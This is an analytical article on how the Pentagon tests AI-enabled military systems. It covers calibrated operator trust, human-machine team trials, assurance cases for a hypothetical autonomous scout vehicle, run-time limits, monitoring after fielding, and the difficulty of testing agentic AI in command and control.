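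The manual also requires the test plan to include a strategy for evaluating the human-machine team and a plan for monitoring changes that call for more testing. The programme manager must set the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must withhold a set of data from developers, including examples unlike the training data. For the boat classifier, those examples would be unfamiliar boats, so testing should reveal its 50% accuracy on them.

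All this applies mainly to supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. As issued, it covers a boat detector but not an assistant built on a large language model.

The manual is a Pentagon rule, so the department can rewrite or withdraw it without asking Congress, and its effect depends on who enforces it. The director of operational testing approves any exceptions for programmes that the director's office oversees. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut that left the office with 46 people, about half its earlier staff. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require. The armed services have their own agencies to run the trials, so testing can continue, but fewer people outside the services can now judge whether a plan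 for evaluating the team is sound.

### What the guidebooks advise

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in February, contains advice from the Pentagon's digital and AI office. The September guidebook covers systems that act physically on their own, but not decision aids. The naval operator's screen could therefore show an aircraft covered by the September guidebook and a classifier covered by the February one. Programmes do not have to follow either guidebook.

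| Subject | What the manual requires | What the guidebooks advise |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Evaluate users' confidence and whether they can interpret the system's decisions | Measure trust in different conditions and compare it with the system's performance |
| The system's limits | Evaluate whether users can predict what it will do, including outside its expected performance | Check what users know about its limits |
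| Unexpected behaviour | Evaluate whether users recognise it and react | Let people and systems interact freely in tests, and follow up anything odd |
| Division of work | Examine what the system and the human are each supposed to do | Submit the division of work for review as part of an assurance case |
| After fielding | Plan for monitoring and for new tests | Field the system in stages, and evaluate its users as well |

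Under the Department of Defense's February guidebook, testers judge calibration by whether a user's reliance on the system matches its performance. They need to check this for individual answers, or at least for groups of similar cases, because an operator who accepts answers at random can still have an acceptance rate equal to the system's overall accuracy.

Testers are also advised to judge training by its effect on representative users, not on engineers, contractors or specially chosen "golden" crews. They should use something better than self-report to measure how well users understand the situation around them, but should leave this measurement out of the plan if nobody will fund it. That seems right, since a commander who reads about a measurement in the plan may assume it was taken.

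The Pentagon has also supported research on how to measure trust. In 2023 its research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. The centre's 2025 guidebook covers how to develop and test lethal autonomous weapons so that they deserve trust. This is only part of calibrated trust. Engineers can make a weapon more trustworthy without correcting its operators' beliefs about it, so measuring calibration also requires data on the operators.

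### Testing people and machines together

The September guidebook recommends measuring whether people in a human-autonomy team know who is responsible for what, share information in time and understand the situation, because questionnaires alone are not enough to evaluate the team. It splits understanding into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Testers could pause a simulated watch and ask a naval operator where each aircraft is, why one has slowed down and where it will go next. If she cannot answer the last question, she is unlikely to notice when the aircraft turns the wrong way.

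What to test depends on the person's role. If she must approve each recommendation, testers should check whether the screen gives her enough information to decide well. If she only supervises, they should check whether the system detects its own problems and alerts her, and whether she then responds effectively. The naval operator approves boat marks while supervising the flying, so testers who study each job separately could miss the moments when both need her attention.

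Simulation makes some of these tests affordable. The guidebook describes trials that combine live, virtual and constructive parts (real equipment, simulators with people in them, and computer models). A real operator could supervise one real aircraft and three simulated ones, and the testers could make all four signal for help in a sudden simulated fog. No aircraft would be lost if she failed. But the result would depend on the quality of the simulation, and crews would learn to expect the fog if it always came at the same time.

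The guidebook also suggests comparing an autonomous system with the standards that trained people must meet. This comparison would supply the person's own accuracy (*h* in the formula for team performance), which a reliability test does not measure. The guidebook acknowledges that suitable human standards may not exist, and many jobs with autonomous systems are too new to have any.

### An assurance case for a scout vehicle

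An assurance case brings these kinds of evidence together. It starts with a claim about the system, breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to check, and gives evidence for each. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The case should also list possible "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail, and answer them.

Suppose an army buys a small autonomous scout vehicle that drives along a track ahead of a platoon's trucks and reports each stretch as clear or blocked, while a soldier watches its camera feed. The top claim is that a platoon can safely use the scout to check unpaved tracks in dry daylight, with one trained soldier supervising.

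| Sub-claim | Evidence | Does a reliability test supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The scout finds obstacles | It missed 12 out of 600 | Yes |
| It stays on the approved route | Analysis of the code that stops it, and trials that try to force it off | Partly |
| It stops and asks for help in conditions it cannot handle | Trials in rain, dust and dusk | Yes, if testers count this as one of its functions |
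| Soldiers notice when it wrongly reports a clear track | 27 out of 30 ordinary soldiers noticed | No |
| A soldier can take over while doing her other jobs | Exercises with radio traffic and other tasks | No |
| The results still hold after updates and in new places | Repeated tests, and records from use | Partly |

The scout misses 2% of obstacles and soldiers overlook 10% of those misses, so at these rates about one obstacle in 500 gets past both. That estimate is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 3.5% for the scout's misses and from about 2% to 27% for the soldiers'. At the upper end of both intervals, about one obstacle in 110 gets through. Testing the scout on four times as many obstacles, with the same miss rate, would improve this pessimistic estimate only to about one in 140, while testing four times as many soldiers would improve it to about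 one in 170.

There is also a defeater, which is that an obstacle the scout misses, such as a wire in long grass, may be hard for people to see too. If the testers used fallen trees to stage the 30 false reports, the soldiers' 90% success is weak evidence that they would notice a wire. If soldiers overlook half of the obstacles that the scout misses, one obstacle in 100 gets past both. The testers could check this by showing soldiers recordings of the 12 obstacles that the scout missed.

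A reliability report would have contained the 2% and perhaps the results from rain and dust. The commander can see from the case what else he is assuming and which of those assumptions is based on only 30 people.

Assurance cases can also give false comfort, because the people who write them usually want approval. The Royal Air Force had a safety case (an assurance case about safety) for its Nimrod patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. They had not seriously looked for defeaters. The job of attacking the argument should go to someone who gains nothing from approval.

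### Widening authority in steps

With task-based certification, a system earns authority for one task at a time, much as a trainee earns qualifications. The army could first certify the scout for open tracks in daylight, with a soldier approving every report. Later it could have the soldier only supervise, and later still certify the scout for dusk. Soldiers would get a useful system early, and the army could withhold the harder tasks until the scout was ready. Certificates might also make trust more specific. A soldier who knows the scout has no certificate for dusk has a reason to doubt it at dusk, even if it did well at noon.

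Giving the scout more authority in steps has a weakness, which is that soldiers may check fewer of its reports as its authority grows. They look at every report when they must approve each one, but may look at few when they only supervise. Suppose the scout misses 2% of obstacles, and soldiers catch 90% of those misses when they approve its reports but 40% when they supervise. The share of obstacles that nobody notices then rises from 0.2% to 1.2%, even though the scout hasn't changed. A good record at one step is therefore weak evidence that the team is ready for the next, and testers need to observe soldiers again each time the scout gains authority.

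Users also find new uses for equipment. The September guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which aircrews learned to use against moving vehicles. Soldiers under pressure will probably try the scout on uncertified tasks, even though the certificate shows the limits of the evidence.

The operators' manual that a test pilot proposed in War on the Rocks would complement certification. A commander learns from a certificate whether the aircraft may do a task, and the manual's ratings would help a pilot plan how closely to watch the aircraft.

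Testers would need a great deal of data to fill the manual with reliable numbers. A manual covering 12 tasks in three kinds of weather would have 36 entries. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the failure rate for one entry is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, so the whole manual would take about 10,800. An update to the system could make some entries wrong. The manual's author would probably have to settle for simulated trials and broad bands such as "low" and "high" risk, which would still help a pilot decide where to look.

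The proposal is easy to test. Researchers could give the manual to half of a group of pilots, have all of them fly with simulated wingmen that sometimes make mistakes, and see which half overrides correct turns less often and incorrect turns more often. The Pentagon's 2024 testing manual already requires testers to evaluate the instructions that users receive.

### Limits on behaviour and monitoring after fielding

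Run-time assurance reduces reliance on the operator. A simple, predictable program monitors the complicated one and takes control if the complicated program is about to break a limit. For the scout, the limits might be a boundary around the approved track and a minimum distance from people. If the driving software steers towards someone, the simple program stops the vehicle whether or not the soldier is paying attention. Engineers can check a short program with fixed rules far more thoroughly than a neural network.

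The F-16's collision avoidance system works in much the same way, except that it limits a pilot rather than driving software. It also shows that people tolerate such limits only if needless interruptions are rare. If a scout stops for every bush, its platoon will look for a way to disable the limit.

A run-time limit can only enforce a rule that somebody can write down and a sensor can check. It can enforce "stay 10 metres from people" if the sensors can find people, but not "do not call a blocked track clear", because a program that could tell whether the track was blocked would make the scout's judgement unnecessary. The guidebook describes defining the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour as a significant challenge, and says that the extra program uses computing power and needs its own testing. It also says that run-time limits are expected to make users more confident. Users should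 be more confident about the behaviour that the limits cover, but a soldier who has seen the scout stop for people may also start to believe its reports about the track.

Monitoring after fielding is meant to catch what earlier testing misses. The September guidebook recommends recording how the system performs, collecting users' comments and having teams try to make the system fail. The Department of Defense's February guidebook adds that programmes should keep evaluating the users, who often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks, and should decide in advance at what drop in performance they will intervene.

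Suppose soldiers normally have to take over from the scout on 2% of its trips, and the army wants to know if this rate doubles. At the normal rate, the army expects 10 takeovers in 500 trips. If it investigates whenever there are 17 or more, it will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time and detect a doubling about 78% of the time.

But a takeover happens only if the soldier notices a problem. If soldiers stop watching, the number of takeovers will fall, and the scout will appear to have improved on the chart. The army could guard against this by having someone review a random sample of recorded trips for obstacles that both the scout and the soldier missed. This work is tedious and likely to be cut, especially when the chart looks good.

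### Agents in command and control

The methods above depend on testers knowing what system they are testing. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked how much confidence current methods can justify in such systems. An agent here is an AI model with memory and tools that pursues a goal over many steps. The researchers reviewed 240 documented test practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, which they put into four groups:

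| Assumption | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can specify what the system will meet and do | An agent chooses its own sources and tools |
| The system stays the same | It remembers earlier work, so it can change without an update |
| Tests of the parts say something about the whole | Agents that give valid answers separately can conflict when they work together |
| A person can supervise it | It is hard to understand and leaves less time to intervene |

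An agent's errors can also compound, because each step uses the result of the one before. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without error only about 82% of the time, assuming errors are independent and nothing corrects them. An agent that checks its own work might do much better, and one that treats an early mistake as fact might do worse. Testers therefore have to examine the whole sequence of steps as well as individual answers.

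Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim about how such a system will behave, but could support narrower claims as the methods mature. For example, "The system gives commanders good options" is too broad to test, but "In this region, using these five sources, the system never sends an order itself" is much easier to test because engineers can enforce part of it with a run-time limit. The researchers also want evidence to have an expiry date, and any remaining uncertainty to have a named owner. Expiry dates are a good idea for simpler systems too, such as a boat detector, because they let a commander see whether the tests are still current.

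Their study reviews methods, supported by interviews with experts, and they did not test any agents. They also did not assess the fourth group, supervision, although a promise of human oversight depends on it more than on any other group. Part of their reason is that operators' reliance can only be calibrated against a defined level of performance. If the agent keeps changing, a measurement of whether its operator trusts it the right amount soon goes out of date.

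The lack of a stable baseline is a serious problem for any overall trust score, but officers can still learn to check certain statements from the agent every time, such as whether a proposed target is near a hospital, however reliable the agent has been that week. Testers could plant errors in those statements and count how many officers catch them.

The Pentagon's 2024 manual is of little help here because it excludes generative AI, which most such agents run on. As issued, the manual has no procedures for this kind of system, although the department has made a public promise about it.

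### Cost, delay and small samples

These methods are expensive. A programme that follows the guidebooks needs simulators, specialists in human performance, ordinary crews who have other duties, and people to analyse the records for years. The Department of Defense's February guidebook says that AI systems need more frequent testing than other systems, and that many programmes lack the time, money or staff for it. It warns that the government's right to see a developer's data depends on the contract, and that the standard wording may not cover the data used to train a model. A test team that requests this data after the contract is signed may have to pay for it or do without.

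Delaying a useful system can also cause deaths. Each extra year of tests on the F-16's collision avoidance system would probably have led to more pilots dying. While an army keeps a good scout vehicle in trials, it sends soldiers down the track instead. Testing the team is therefore most justified when a wrong answer from the machine would do a lot of harm and the operator is supposed to catch it. If the operator has little influence on the result, as with an unconscious pilot, testers can reasonably spend most of their money on testing the machine.

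The shortage of operators is harder to solve. Suppose testers want to know whether a new display raises the share of soldiers who catch the scout's errors from 60% to 80%. If each soldier sees one error, the testers need about 80 soldiers with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study of robotic vehicles at Fort Carson had 12 soldiers in all. Testers could show each soldier more errors, but that would probably make the soldiers more alert to errors.

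Small tests are much better at showing that something is wrong than at showing that it is safe. If six out of ten soldiers accept a false report, the lower end of the confidence interval is still about a quarter of soldiers, which is enough to justify sending the display back to its designers.

The September guidebook acknowledges that the military's measures for human-autonomy teams are not yet comprehensive or mature. Familiar measures such as reaction time may miss much of what matters when people and machines depend on each other. The methods also assume that people respond predictably, which may not be true under stress. These limits are a good reason not to make a team's "trust score" a condition of approval, but they do not justify ignoring trust, because testers do not need a mature theory to give a crew a wrong answer and see how they respond.

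### Whether these methods improve results

There is little direct evidence that any of these methods leads to better results in service. The most specific result in the guidebook comes from a hazard analysis by Bowers and Thomas in 2023, before test flights of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The method, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid.
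2. Draw who and what controls the system, and what information each controller receives.
3. Look for control actions that would be dangerous if someone gave them, failed to give them, or gave them at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out what could cause each one.

After the aircraft had been through the required safety reviews, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Some of the issues concerned the transfer of control between the human and the software. The procedures for this were sometimes ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to return control safely might not have been safe.

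This shows that the official reviews had missed many problems, including some that counting successful flights would not have revealed. We can't tell from this how many accidents the changes prevented, because some of the 50 issues might never have caused one. Another team might also have found different issues, since the guidebook warns that the quality of such an analysis depends heavily on who does it.

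Evidence from systems in use is indirect. Testing the F-16's automatic recovery with pilots very likely helped to win their trust, but every F-16 with the system got the same carefully tuned version, so there is no other version to compare it with. The Swedish mammography trial is a good example of a team test, but its result supports the screening procedure and does not show whether hospitals that run such tests do better than those that do not.

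An army could find out more cheaply than Sweden did. It could field the scout to 40 platoons and give 20 of them, chosen at random, the extra measures: practice on its real mistakes, a handbook of its limits, and certificates whose scope widens in steps. The rest would get the usual training. Six months later, without warning, testers would send each platoon a false report that the track is clear and record whether anyone stopped the trucks.
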